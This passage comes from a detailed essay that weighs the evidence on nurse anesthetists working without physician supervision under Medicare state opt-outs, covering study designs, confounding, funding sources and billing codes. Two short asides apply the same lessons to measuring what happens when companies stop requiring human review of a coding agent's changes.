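The table also doesn't show whether a surgeon was supervising when a nurse anesthetist worked alone. Every surgeon in the opt-out states could have stopped supervising the day after the governor's letter without changing the percentages, so the share of all cases in which practice changed could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a fifth. Even if surgeons did stop supervising, it might have made little practical difference, since they already deferred to the anesthetist during operations.

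There are several reasons to expect that opting out changed little. In 1999, nurse anesthetists in the future opt-out states already worked alone two and a half times as often as those elsewhere, so the governors were partly approving what hospitals already did. The rule also applied to hospitals more than to anesthetists. *Practice model trends in Medicare payments across states and regions* explains that Medicare pays nurse anesthetists their own fee for fully independent work, while the facility must meet the supervision condition to get its payment. After a governor lifted that condition, each hospital still had to choose to change its practice, and state law or its own bylaws could prevent it from doing so.

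### How a small change can hide a large harm

Even a dangerous policy can look harmless in statewide figures if it affects few patients. Suppose, for illustration, that an opt-out leads hospitals to drop supervision in 5 percent of cases, and that this raises the death rate in those cases from 25 per 1,000, roughly the rate the 2010 study found, to 27.5. Those patients are 10 percent more likely to die, but the death rate among all surgery patients in the state rises by only 5 percent of 2.5, or 0.125 deaths per 1,000.

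The statewide effect is 20 times smaller than the effect on the patients concerned, so detecting it takes about 400 times as many patients, because the required sample grows with the square of that ratio. With the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 64,000 patients in each to detect a rise from 25 deaths per 1,000 to 27.5. Detecting a rise from 25 to 25.125 takes about 25 million in each.

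Dulisse and Cromwell had data on 26,876 hospital stays that took place after a state opted out. If they had used every Medicare claim instead of a 5 percent sample, their fourteen states would have supplied about 200,000 stays a year. At that rate, collecting 25 million stays would have taken more than a century.

Knowing which patients lost supervision would help a lot. In the example, researchers could find 64,000 of them among 1.3 million stays, which is six or seven years of complete Medicare claims from the same states. That comparison would be feasible but flawed, since hospitals choose which cases go unsupervised and would presumably choose the easy ones.

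Knowing only the overall share of cases affected is much less useful. Dividing the statewide increase of 0.125 by 5 percent recovers the figure of 2.5, but it also multiplies the margin of error by 20. A margin of one death per 1,000 patients statewide becomes 20 per 1,000 for the affected patients, which is close to the total death rate.

### Anesthesiologists' work after an opt-out

If hospitals had used opt-outs to do without anesthesiologists' supervision, anesthesiologists should have spent less time supervising. Baird, O'Donnell and Martsolf (2020), in *Effects of Opting-Out from Federal Nurse Anesthetists' Supervision Requirements*, looked for this drop in California, which opted out in 2009. Using 2007 and 2013 national surveys of ASA members, they matched Californian anesthesiologists with similar ones elsewhere and compared how the two groups' work had changed.

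The California anesthesiologists' total working hours did not change, nor did the time they spent supervising nurse anesthetists. But they spent fewer hours on direct clinical care, did more of their work during operations and less afterwards, and supervised residents (physicians in training) in a larger share of their cases. Baird and colleagues called these responses "small but real".

The unchanged supervision time is the most relevant finding because it bears directly on the activity the opt-out was meant to make optional. But it comes from one state, and anything else that changed for Californian anesthesiologists between 2007 and 2013 could have affected it. The state's health department also kept insisting on physicians' orders after the opt-out, so supervision time might have fallen in a state with clearer rules. The surveys did not cover surgeons, whose supervision the Medicare rule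 had also accepted.

*Effect of State Opt-Out of From the Federal Supervision Requirements*, an earlier conference paper by Baird, Martsolf and O'Donnell (2017), reported that anesthesiologists' typical workload fell after opt-outs, but the published article found no change in total hours. This difference makes the smaller findings look fragile. When they presented the paper, Baird and Martsolf worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and O'Donnell was at the University of Pittsburgh. O'Donnell is a nurse anesthetist and Martsolf is a nurse, according to the credentials listed in Baird, O'Donnell and Martsolf (2020).

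*Provider turf wars and Medicare payment rules* (Munnich, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similarly small response in billing. After nurse anesthetists gained independence, anesthesiologists billed only 3 percent less for supervising them. The economists found no evidence that facilities used nurse anesthetists more, and they warned policymakers against overestimating the effect of removing such rules.

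This 3 percent is probably the most useful number in the literature for judging the outcome studies. Care teams handled 37 percent of cases in Dulisse and Cromwell's opt-out states. If an opt-out removed the anesthesiologist's supervision from 3 percent of those, it would affect about 1.1 percent of all cases, or one in ninety. Using 1.1 percent instead of 5 percent in the example above cuts the statewide increase to about 0.03 deaths per 1,000. The sample would then have to be about 8,000 times, rather than 400 times, as large as one made up only of affected patients.

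*Anesthesia staffing models and geographic prevalence* points the same way, using Medicare claims from 2014. It found that how hospitals and surgery centers staffed anesthesia was related to the facility's own characteristics and its rural or urban location, rather than to whether its state had opted out. One year of data can't show what an opt-out changed, but by then the early states had been free of the supervision rule for about a decade. The paper adds that independent practice may ease shortages without lowering the quality of care, but a study of staffing patterns can't establish that.

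### Access to surgery

Most governors who opted out said they wanted to improve access to anesthesia. They hoped that hospitals unable to recruit an anesthesiologist could perform more operations. Eric Sun of Stanford University and various coauthors tested this in three studies.

In *The Effect of "Opt-Out" Regulation on Access to Surgical Care*, Sun, Dexter and Miller (2016) used the National Inpatient Sample, a large federal database of hospital stays. They tested whether opting out increased the share of patients who received a procedure for appendicitis, a blocked bowel, gallstones in the bile duct or a broken hip after being admitted with one of these conditions. The overall share rose by 0.03 percentage points after an opt-out (confidence interval −0.84 to 0.91), with a small increase among appendicitis patients.

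The interval is narrow enough to rule out an improvement for more than about one in 110 patients. But the measure had little room to improve, because in any state most people admitted with appendicitis or a broken hip have an operation. If a small hospital has no anesthetist, it will probably send the patient to another hospital, and the database will count that patient as treated, even though poor access caused a delay and a journey.

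A later study by Sun's group, summarized by HealthDay (2017), used Medicare claims for seven procedures, including cataract surgery, colonoscopy and hip and knee replacement, to see whether patients had to leave their home zip code and how far they traveled. The share who left their zip code fell only for hip replacement, by 2.2 percent. The P value for that result was 0.007, about the cutoff a researcher would normally use when testing seven procedures.

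Among patients who did travel, the estimated change in distance ranged from 7.9 km less for appendectomy to 1.6 km more for hip replacement. None of these changes was statistically significant, but that does not prove that nothing improved, and a trip almost 8 km shorter would matter to someone with appendicitis. Appendicitis was also the exception in the study of urgent conditions. This may be a coincidence, but if opt-outs helped anyone, it could plausibly have been emergency patients near small hospitals.

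The third study, by Sun, Miller and Halzack (2016), measured how much anesthesia Medicare patients received in the three years before and after each opt-out, and compared the change with the trend in other states. It found no increase in access. AORN's *Are Anesthesia Opt-Outs Worth It?* reported that most opt-out states had slower growth. Slower growth doesn't necessarily mean worse access, because use also depends on how many people need surgery and how often doctors order anesthesia for minor procedures.

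ASA funded the third study, and Thomas Miller, a coauthor of all three, worked for ASA, which had an interest in showing that opt-outs bring no benefit. Still, the results are what one would expect if practice barely changed, and the billing study by Munnich and colleagues independently supports that explanation. But if practice barely changed, the three studies are poor evidence about what would happen to access if hospitals used many more nurse anesthetists working on their own.

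### Surgery volumes and the cost finding

ASA also funded the broadest study of access, which is also the main study of cost. *Assessing the impact of state "opt-out" policy* (Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues, 2017) used the National Inpatient Sample for 1998–2011 to compare hospitals in states that opted out with hospitals elsewhere, before and after the opt-outs. Each hospital served as its own baseline, which removes fixed differences between hospitals, such as those between a small one in Montana and a large one in New York. The consulting firm Avalon Health Economics did the work, and Miller supervised it for ASA and co-wrote the paper.

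Opt-out hospitals performed about 40 more inpatient operations a year than expected, an increase of 1.8 percent that was not statistically significant. The authors concluded that opting out had no measurable effect on access. But their published statistics imply a confidence interval from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of 7 or 8 percent, so the data don't rule out a worthwhile improvement in access.

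Researchers compared outpatient surgery in three opt-out states (California, Colorado and Kentucky) with Florida, Maryland and New Jersey. They found no significant change across all facilities, but freestanding surgery centers in the opt-out states performed about 310 fewer procedures a year, a drop of 23 percent. Permission to work without supervision seems unlikely to have caused this drop. Colorado's opt-out was still limited to small or rural hospitals, so it could not have affected most of the state's surgery centers. Some other difference between the six states probably explains the result.

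The result that attracts most attention is that the average surgical stay cost $1,815, or about 8.7 percent, more than expected after an opt-out. The published statistics imply a range of roughly 2 to 16 percent. The increase remained when the researchers excluded children's operations or the most complex surgery, but it was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at hip and knee replacements, which are common and fairly uniform.

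The average increase of $1,815 is very hard to attribute to anesthesia, because the cases that opting out changed would have to account for all of it. If opting out changed 5 percent of cases, each of them would have had to cost $36,300 more. Based on the study's figures, an ordinary surgical stay probably cost around $21,000, so the bill for these patients would have had to nearly triple. If only 1.1 percent of cases changed, the extra cost per case would be over $160,000. Even if every nurse anesthetist working alone lost a surgeon's supervision, which would affect about a fifth of all cases, each of those cases would have had to cost about $8,600 more.

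Schneider and colleagues suggested that when no physician supervises, nurse anesthetists take longer and their patients have more complications. To support the claim about complications, they cited a commentary on pain management, a report on the anesthesia labor market and Sun's study of urgent cases, none of which is a study of surgical complications. They acknowledged that hospital costs in opt-out states might have risen for reasons their model did not include.

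The cost data were also thin. Many hospitals lacked the ratio needed to convert charges into costs, which left 1,339 of 13,573 yearly hospital records. The cost figures started in 2001, so the six states that opted out by the end of 2002 had at most one year of cost data from before the policy. The finding is weak evidence that opt-outs raise costs, but it counts against the claim that they produced large savings for hospitals.

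The study's main limitation is that it did not measure whether the number of nurse anesthetists or anesthesiologists, or their workloads, had changed. For this reason, the authors called opt-out status a "black box".

### Permission to skip review of an AI system's work

Like a governor who sends an opt-out letter, a company that stops requiring engineers to approve a coding agent's changes has given people permission to skip a check. Suppose the defect rate stays level over the next three months, but engineers still review 95 percent of the changes out of habit or because a customer's contract requires it. The company has then mostly measured the quality of reviewed work and learned little about the effect of skipping review.

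The company therefore has to measure how often staff waive approval. This should be far easier than in a hospital, because the software can record whether a person approved each change before release and how long they spent looking at it. The time matters because an approval given in two seconds may be no more of a check than supervision by a surgeon who is busy operating. If reviewers had already stopped reading the changes, dropping the requirement would make no difference, and the unchanged defect rate would not show how much careful review helps.

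With such records, the company can look for defects in unreviewed changes instead of trying to detect a small rise in total defects. It still has to account for the fact that engineers may waive review mainly on trivial changes, so ideally it would randomly choose some of the changes that skip review.

The share of unreviewed work can also grow long after the evaluation ends. Hospitals were slow to use their new freedom, partly because state laws, bylaws and contracts restricted them. A software company can go from releasing 5 percent of changes without review to releasing all of them that way by switching one setting. That would include the hardest changes, which engineers had until then chosen to keep reviewing.

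## Comparisons of patients by who gave their anesthesia

Statewide figures dilute the effect of dropping supervision, so most researchers have compared patients by whether an anesthesiologist, a nurse anesthetist or a care team gave their anesthesia. A study in Pennsylvania found about 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients when no anesthesiologist directed the case, but studies of other states and of childbirth found no clear difference. None of these studies assigned patients at random, and unrecorded differences between patients could easily produce a gap as large as Pennsylvania's.

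### Which patients each profession treats

Beecher and Todd studied 599,548 anesthetics given at ten institutions between 1948 and 1952 and found substantially higher death rates among anesthesiologists' patients than among nurse anesthetists' patients. Both groups were in similar physical condition, so the researchers concluded that anesthesiologists must have had harder cases in ways the study hadn't measured, according to *Surgical Mortality and Type of Anesthesia Provider* (Pine, Holt and Lou, 2003). Beecher and Todd were probably right, but they had no data to show it.

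The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, has better records. They include each patient's rating on the ASA physical status scale, which the anesthetist assigns before surgery. Class I patients are healthy, class IV patients have a disease that constantly threatens their life, and class V patients will probably die without the operation. Between October 2013 and March 2015, nurse anesthetists worked without supervision on 18.4 percent of class I patients, 9.8 percent of class III patients and 5.8 percent of class V patients.

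This sorting can create a large difference in death rates by itself. Classes IV and V made up 7.6 percent of the unsupervised nurse anesthetists' patients, compared with 12.0 percent for anesthesiologists working alone or with a resident. Classes I and II together made up 38.9 percent of the nurse anesthetists' patients and 24.3 percent of the anesthesiologists'. As an invented example, suppose that 0.3 percent of patients in classes I and II die, 1.5 percent in class III and 6 percent in classes IV and V, whoever gives the anesthesia. The overall death rate would then be 1.38 percent for the nurse anesthetists and 1.75 percent for the anesthesiologists. The nurse anesthetists' patients would be 21 percent less likely to die, even with no difference in skill.

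Sorting also happens between hospitals. Unsupervised nurse anesthetists handled 0.3 percent of cases in the most complex veterans' hospitals and 73.6 percent in the least complex. Small hospitals tend to send their sickest patients to bigger ones, which again makes nurse anesthetists' results look better. But small hospitals also have fewer specialists and less equipment for rescuing a patient, which makes the results look worse. The bias can therefore go in either direction, and we can't tell which from death rates alone.

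Kudsk-Iversen and colleagues (2020) ran into the same difficulty in *Anaesthesia care providers employed in humanitarian settings by Médecins Sans Frontières*. The study covers 173,084 operations over ten years. In places that lacked health care but were not at war, 0.1 percent of patients died during surgery in projects led by nurse anesthetists and 0.3 percent in those led by anesthesiologists, but the nurse-led projects did more caesarean sections and less trauma surgery. In projects led by people with no anesthesia certificate, 0.2 percent died, also below the anesthesiologists' rate. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that uncertified staff are safer than anesthesiologists, and the nurse anesthetists' lower rate is no better evidence that nurse anesthetists are safer.

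### The Pennsylvania study

In *Anesthesiologist direction and patient outcomes* (2000), Silber, Kennedy and colleagues used Medicare claims for elderly patients who had general or orthopedic surgery in Pennsylvania between 1991 and 1994. They called a case "directed" if an anesthesiologist billed for giving the anesthesia or for medically directing the person who gave it. The study covered 194,430 directed patients and 23,010 undirected ones from 245 hospitals.

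After adjustment for 64 patient variables, 42 procedure variables and 11 hospital characteristics, undirected patients still had 8 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days, or 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000. Complications were equally common in both groups, but among patients who had one, there were 6.9 more deaths per 1,000 in the undirected group. Silber (2000), in an issue brief with the same title as the study, argued that this rate of death after complications, called the failure-to-rescue rate, depends more on the staff's skill and training and less on how accurately the claims describe the patient.

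The gap remained when the researchers left out emergencies, when they left out patients with no anesthesia bill (61 percent of the undirected group), and when they adjusted for each hospital. The hospital adjustment is the most persuasive because it largely removes differences in equipment and nursing between hospitals. If Pennsylvania's hospitals gave their harder cases to anesthesiologists, the true gap would be larger than 8 percent.

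The undirected patients, though, were sicker by several recorded measures. More of them had heart failure, an irregular heartbeat or diabetes, and more came in through the emergency room, but fewer had cancer. People with more recorded illness often have more unrecorded illness too. Many patients who need a palliative procedure after an operation are already dying. Pine and colleagues add that the study counted these patients as undirected if a nurse anesthetist worked undirected on the palliative procedure, even when an anesthesiologist had handled the original operation.

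A small difference in unrecorded illness could have produced the result. For example, if 10 percent of directed patients and 15 percent of undirected patients had a condition that tripled the risk of death but was missing from the claims, the undirected patients would die about 8 percent more often. The estimate was also imprecise. Its P value, just under 0.04, implies a confidence interval for the odds ratio from barely above 1.00 to about 1.16.

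Critics have mostly attacked the size of the effect. An extra 2.5 deaths per 1,000 is 500 to 750 times the Institute of Medicine's estimate of the entire death rate from anesthesia. Silber replied that intensive care often delays deaths caused in the operating room, so anesthesia may matter much more than people had recognized. That is plausible, but his group's later work makes the figure look less like the effect of direction by an anesthesiologist. In Pennsylvania claims from the same years, patients of midcareer anesthesiologists without board certification had 13 percent higher odds of death than other patients. Most patients in both groups had an anesthesiologist, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between patients with and without one, so either individual skill matters enormously or the adjustments leave a lot out.

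The study can address whether an anesthesiologist's involvement helps, which matters to a hospital deciding whom to hire, but it did not test the Medicare rule. Silber acknowledged that every patient in it ostensibly had a supervising physician, as the rule required, though not necessarily an anesthesiologist. According to AANA, the Health Care Financing Administration concluded that the analysis could not show how nurse anesthetists perform with or without physician supervision.

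### Studies that found no clear gap

Pine and colleagues designed their study to avoid the weaknesses they saw in the Pennsylvania one. They studied Medicare patients in 22 states who had one of eight operations, such as a knee replacement, mastectomy or gallbladder removal, between 1995 and 1997. They left out emergencies, hospitals that rarely did the operation, and patients whose bills didn't clearly identify the anesthetist. This cut the number of cases from 586,422 to 404,194. The table compares deaths in the hospital with the number the researchers' model predicted from the patients' risk and hospital type.

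| Who gave the anesthesia | Patients | Deaths | Predicted deaths | Deaths divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologist alone | 134,335 | 604 | 581.6 | 1.04 |
| Nurse anesthetist alone | 33,151 | 151 | 146.5 | 1.03 |
| Care team | 236,708 | 796 | 822.9 | 0.97 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the type of anesthetist does not affect deaths in hospital after these operations, which is a firmer statement than the data support. Relative to their predicted risk, patients of nurse anesthetists working alone died about 3 percent more often than all the other patients, with a confidence interval from roughly 13 percent less often to 22 percent more often. The Pennsylvania study's 8 percent is well inside that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other on relative risk. The 22-state study does rule out 2.5 extra deaths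 per 1,000 among patients like these, since fewer than 4 per 1,000 died at all.

The breakdown by hospital helps separate the two kinds of sorting. At 191 hospitals only nurse anesthetists gave anesthesia, so nobody could pass a hard case to an anesthesiologist in the same hospital. There, 61 patients died, compared with 68 predicted. At the 171 hospitals that used all three arrangements, 46 patients of nurse anesthetists working alone died, compared with 35 predicted. Anesthesiologists working alone in those hospitals also lost more patients than predicted (108 against 90.5), so the nurse anesthetists' excess deaths are not good evidence that anesthesiologists are safer. Care teams lost fewer patients than predicted (115 against 135.4).

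Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide spread, though this is one of several subgroups and the paper reports no test of it. Patients may do better with two trained people than with one, or these hospitals may have scheduled care teams for patients who were healthier than their records suggested.

Needleman and Minnick (2009) avoided the sorting of patients within hospitals by comparing whole hospitals, using data on 1,141,641 obstetric patients at 369 hospitals in six states. Anesthesia complications occurred in 0.27 percent of patients at hospitals where only anesthesiologists gave anesthesia and in 0.23 percent where only nurse anesthetists did. Hospitals with other arrangements had rates of 0.24 to 0.37 percent, none statistically different from the rate at anesthesiologist-only hospitals. The pattern was similar for other outcomes.

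This design does not remove the sorting of patients between hospitals, since women with dangerous pregnancies often give birth in large centers. *Health Services Research, March 2010* (Palmer, 2010), written on behalf of ASA's committee on obstetrical anesthesia, publicized a commentary in which Neuman, Schwartz and Fleisher made a similar criticism. They wrote that unobserved clinical differences meant the study could not settle the relative safety of the arrangements. Their objection seems fair, and it also applies to the Pennsylvania study.

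### Outpatients who did not go home

Memtsoudis and colleagues (2012) reported a much larger difference in outpatient knee and shoulder surgery. According to ASA's *Outcomes Research* (2021), national survey data from 1996 and 2006, covering more than 2.4 million cases, showed that the odds of an "unexpected disposition" were 80 percent higher when a nurse anesthetist worked alone than when an anesthesiologist provided the care.

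ASA describes this outcome as admission to the hospital or death, which makes it sound more alarming than it was. *Anesthesia Care Provided by Nurses*, a review by Banerjee and Askin for the Canadian health technology agency CADTH, explains that it covered any destination other than the patient's home, including a stay for observation or a transfer to a recovery facility. The review also reports that care teams did not differ significantly from anesthesiologists working alone.

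AANA objects that the study did not adjust for patients' other illnesses, for region or for how late in the day the operation ended. Illness is a weak explanation for such a large gap. To account for the gap, an unrecorded condition that tripled the chance of not going home would have to affect 58 percent of the nurse anesthetists' patients and only 10 percent of the anesthesiologists'. Local differences in how readily patients are kept overnight are a more plausible explanation. A rural surgery center whose patients live two hours away may keep many of them overnight as a precaution, and rural centers are where nurse anesthetists most often work alone. The finding justifies a closer study of outpatient surgery, but it's not good evidence that 80 percent more patients came to harm.

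### What the adjustments miss

Researchers deal with sorting by adjusting for whatever the records contain. The table lists the main tools and what each one leaves out.

| Tool | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Base units | How complex the anesthesia for a procedure usually is | How sick the patient is |
| Diagnosis-related groups | The broad category Medicare uses to pay for the hospital stay | Differences between patients within a category |
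| Comorbidity lists | Whether the patient has heart failure, diabetes and so on | How severe each illness is, and often when it began |
| Hospital characteristics | Size, teaching status, nurse staffing | How the hospital assigns patients to anesthetists |
| Physical status scale | The anesthetist's own judgment of the patient's condition | The procedure's difficulty, and the scale is absent from Medicare claims |

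Small differences in these measures matter because the effects in dispute are small. In Dulisse and Cromwell's 2005 data from the opt-out states, anesthesiologists working alone averaged 8.3 base units and nurse anesthetists working alone averaged 7.2. At 7 percent more risk per unit, that gap means nearly 8 percent more risk for the anesthesiologists' patients, which is about the size of the Pennsylvania effect. A study that adjusted for base units but missed a difference in patients' health that affected risk as much could therefore show an effect of that size where none exists, or hide a real one.

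For part of their analysis, Dulisse and Cromwell took the procedures that both professions performed and recalculated the anesthesiologists' death rate as if they had done them in the same proportions as the nurse anesthetists. If half of the nurse anesthetists' cases were hip operations, for example, then hip operations would also get half the weight in the anesthesiologists' rate. This adjusts for the mix of operations, but it wouldn't correct for the anesthesiologists' hip patients being frailer.

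Adjusting for too many diagnoses can also hide harm caused by the anesthesia. Medicare's records in the 1990s did not distinguish an illness the patient arrived with from a complication that began in the hospital. If poor anesthesia damages a patient's heart, the claim may list heart failure, and the adjustment will then raise the patient's predicted risk of death as if the heart failure had been there before surgery. To limit this problem, Pine and colleagues used a New York database that did make the distinction, and dropped any diagnosis that was more often a complication than an existing illness.

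Their model predicted deaths well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 percent of the time. For mastectomy the figure was only 67 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. But a model that predicts well can still leave bias in the comparison. It might reliably distinguish an 85-year-old with heart failure from a healthy 66-year-old, yet miss whatever made a surgeon ask for an anesthesiologist on the day of surgery.

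### Designs that use chance

Researchers can avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects who treats the patient but has no other connection with how the patient fares. A staff member's day off is a good example, because the patients who come in that day should be no sicker than usual. The researchers then compare patients by who was available, which is close to random, instead of by who treated them.

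Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of patients get a certain kind of anesthetist on days when many of that kind are on duty, and 10 percent do on days when few are. Suppose also that deaths per 1,000 patients are 17.3 on the days with many and 17.0 on the days with few. Staffing changed the anesthetist for only 30 percent of patients, so those patients must account for the whole difference of 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by 30 percent gives one extra death per 1,000 of those patients. The division also makes the margin of error more than three times as large, so the method needs a lot of data.

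Eric Sun's group used this method in 2018 to compare care teams in which an anesthesiologist supervised a nurse anesthetist with teams in which the anesthesiologist supervised an anesthesiologist assistant, a non-physician who always works under an anesthesiologist. The study covered 443,098 Medicare operations from 2004 to 2011. Its instrument was the share of each hospital's cases that involved assistants on the day of the operation, which varies with vacations, sick days and part-time schedules.

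After adjustment, 1.6 percent of patients died with an assistant on the team and 1.7 percent with a nurse anesthetist. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.3 percentage points lower with assistants to 0.1 higher, so the study could rule out more than about one extra death per 1,000 patients with assistants.

A raw comparison of spending can be misleading. Patients with an assistant on the team cost $1,827 more than the others before adjustment and $56 less after it. Comparing patients within the same hospital, without using daily staffing, gave almost the same result as the adjusted comparison. Most of the raw gap therefore probably came from which hospitals employ assistants and which patients those hospitals treat.

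The instrument has a weakness because the data showed only who did the cases, not who was on duty. A day with unusual patients might therefore have changed both the staffing share and the results. Still, this design is far stronger than those of the other comparisons in this literature.

David Chan and Yiqun Chen used similar reasoning in the Veterans Health Administration's emergency departments. A patient who arrives when more nurse practitioners are on duty is more likely to see one instead of a physician, for reasons unrelated to the illness. The nurse practitioners used more resources and had somewhat worse results on average, although the best of them outperformed many physicians. Diagnosing an unknown illness is different work from giving anesthesia, so the result is weak evidence about nurse anesthetists. But it shows that a difference between professions can appear when patients'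 illnesses don't determine who treats them.

Neither study tested unsupervised anesthesia. Sun's group excluded operations in states that had opted out, to make sure that an anesthesiologist was supervising. A small hospital with one anesthesiologist would be a good place to try the method, by comparing patients treated while she was on vacation with patients treated while she was working. The comparison would fail if surgeons postponed difficult operations until she returned, so the researcher would have to check the schedule for such delays.

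### What the systematic reviews concluded

Repeated independent reviews since 2004 have never found enough good evidence to favor either physician or nurse anesthetists. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of physician and nurse anaesthetists* (2004) found four relevant studies from 1990 to 2003, all open to confounding.

Ten years later, Lewis, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) published a Cochrane review, *Physician anaesthetists versus non-physician providers of anaesthesia for surgical patients*. They found six studies with 1,563,820 participants, five from the United States and a small one from Haiti. None was randomized, and the studies differed too much to combine their results. They judged that three had adjusted adequately for differences between patients, and concluded that "no definitive statement can be made" about which kind of care is better.

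Both associations claimed that the review supported them. ASA's *Nurse anesthetist care not equal to physician anesthesiologist led care* (2014) said the review had found no scientific evidence that nurse anesthetists' care is as safe as physicians'. AANA describes the same review as showing that the evidence for better care by physicians "is just not there". Both statements are accurate, but each puts the burden of proof on the other side. ASA's headline is inaccurate, because the review couldn't determine whether the two kinds of care differ.

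ASA also emphasizes the reviewers' remark that randomizing patients might be unacceptable to health services, ethics committees and patients. It interprets this as an admission that anesthesia by a nurse without a physician's oversight "may be too risky to even test". But the reviewers were describing what people would accept, and people can reject a trial even when the care being tested is safe.

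The Department of Veterans Affairs commissioned an evidence brief in 2014, while considering whether its nurses should practice independently. According to ASA, the brief rated the evidence on nurse anesthetists as insufficient and at high risk of bias. It also said the studies gave no guidance on which patients to assign to a nurse anesthetist working alone, or on whether nurse anesthetists could safely manage more complex surgery in small, isolated hospitals. This is probably the most useful criticism in any of the reviews, because an administrator has to decide about particular patients, and average results for the patients hospitals already assigned to nurse anesthetists don't help much with that.

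Banerjee and Askin searched the literature up to June 2021 and reached no definite conclusion either. They worried that sicker patients might go to physicians and that the studies did not record which type of anesthesia patients had. They thought randomized trials were unlikely, for ethical and practical reasons, and asked for prospective studies with more accurate records.

*Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* (Bognini, Oko and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 studies of work that passed from specialists to people with less training. Only five dealt with anesthesia, and their findings conflicted. The reviewers rated 19 of the 39 non-randomized studies at critical risk of bias from confounding and none at low risk.

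The remaining study, a randomized trial in Sierra Leone, compared hernia repairs by doctors with repairs by clinicians who had no medical degree but had trained in surgery for three years. Hernias came back within a year in 6.9 percent of the doctors' patients and 0.9 percent of the clinicians'. The doctors weren't specialist surgeons, and the operation was elective and fairly simple. But the trial shows that researchers can sometimes randomize who does the work, at least when the patients are at low risk. A British review from 2024, *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, still describes the American studies of independent practice as contradictory.

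### Who paid for the research

The Cochrane reviewers noted that four of the six studies they reviewed had funding that could have influenced how the researchers reported the results. The table shows the main American findings by funding source.

| Study | Main finding | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Silber and colleagues | More deaths without an anesthesiologist's direction | Independent, according to ASA; included federal money |
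| Pine and colleagues | No significant difference in deaths | Partly the AANA Foundation |
| Needleman and Minnick | No systematic difference in childbirth | AANA, according to Palmer |
| Dulisse and Cromwell | No detectable harm after opt-outs | AANA |
| Memtsoudis and colleagues | More outpatients not going home | Independent, according to ASA |
| Negrusa and colleagues | No significant difference in complications | Apparently AANA |
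| Sun's group (2018) | No difference between two kinds of care team | ASA |

All four studies with AANA funding found no significant harm to patients when nurse anesthetists worked without an anesthesiologist, the result AANA wanted. ASA also funded research whose results suit it. The finding about care teams supports wider use of assistants who can't work without an anesthesiologist, and the ASA-funded studies of opt-outs found no gain in access. The two studies that found worse results without an anesthesiologist had no declared funding from either association, but both appeared in anesthesiology journals, as AANA points out.

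This pattern could arise without anyone being dishonest. An association can choose a question whose answer it expects to like, and can decline to pay for the next study. AANA also has an advantage because it prefers a finding of no difference. ASA has observed that it is much easier to find no difference between two groups than to find one. Small samples and inaccurate records tend to produce that result, so a sponsor that wants it has little reason to pay for a better design. ASA benefited in the same way when its studies found no improvement in access.

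The ASA-funded comparison of care teams is the most convincing null result in the table because of its design and narrow confidence interval, but few people outside the two professions were asking the question it addresses. AANA has called the research "imperfect" in a release about its own review, which concluded that politics and professional interests drive supervision policy.

### Easy tasks and an AI system's record

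Nurse anesthetists who work alone mostly treat healthier patients in simpler hospitals, which makes their record look better. Software companies' records for their coding agents will look better for the same reason if engineers skip review mainly on trivial changes.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes. Engineers approve 9,000 easy ones without review, and 9 of those are defective. They review the 1,000 hard ones and catch 30 defects. If nobody reviewed anything, at least 39 defects would get through, the 9 from the easy changes and the 30 that the engineers used to catch. A manager who looked only at the unreviewed changes, which have one defect per 1,000, might expect about 10, because that rate leaves out the hard changes.

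If the manager adjusted for difficulty, for example by the number of lines changed, the adjustment would have the same flaw as base units. A one-line change to the code that checks passwords can be far more dangerous than a thousand lines of new comments, and the engineer who asked for a review knew that. No adjustment helps with tasks that the agent has never done unreviewed. If engineers have always checked changes to the payment system, the company has no data on unreviewed ones, just as the most complex veterans' hospitals had almost no unsupervised cases.

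A company could run a fairer test by letting changes through without review whenever the assigned reviewer was on vacation. The changes that skipped review would then be close to a random sample, including some hard ones. The company would need a way to undo the bad ones quickly, and it would have to check that engineers weren't saving their riskiest changes for the reviewer's return.

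## What billing codes and rare outcomes can and cannot reveal

Many American studies use two-letter codes on Medicare bills to identify who gave the anesthesia and diagnosis codes to identify complications. Hospitals and anesthetists fill in these codes to get paid, and the codes leave out much of what researchers need. The samples were also small, so even with perfect records, Dulisse and Cromwell's 2010 study would probably have missed an increase in deaths large enough to alarm any hospital.

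### How a bill becomes a label

Anesthetists add a two-letter code, called a modifier, to each Medicare bill to show how they divided the work. The table lists the main modifiers, based on CMS's *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017) and *Anesthesiologist Assistants (AAs)*.

| Modifier | Who bills with it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AA | Anesthesiologist | Gave the anesthesia personally |
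| QY | Anesthesiologist | Medically directed one nurse anesthetist |
| QK | Anesthesiologist | Medically directed two to four cases at once |
| AD | Anesthesiologist | Supervised more than four cases at once |
| QX | Nurse anesthetist | Worked with medical direction by a physician |
| QZ | Nurse anesthetist | Worked without medical direction by a physician |

"Medical direction" has a strict meaning here. To bill for it, an anesthesiologist has to do seven things for each patient:

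- examine the patient beforehand
- prescribe the anesthesia plan
- take part in the most demanding steps, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them
- make sure that a qualified person does the rest
- check on the anesthesia at frequent intervals
- stay close enough to deal with emergencies
- provide care after the anesthesia

An anesthesiologist who does all of this but is busy next door when the patient wakes up can no longer bill for medical direction. In 2019 Novitas, a contractor that processes Medicare claims, advised that in that case the nurse anesthetist should bill with QZ and the anesthesiologist should not bill at all, according to Coronis Health's *Cracking the Code* (2024). The same advice applied if the anesthesiologist merely failed to note the periodic checks on the chart. In the claims data, these cases look as if the nurse anesthetist worked alone.

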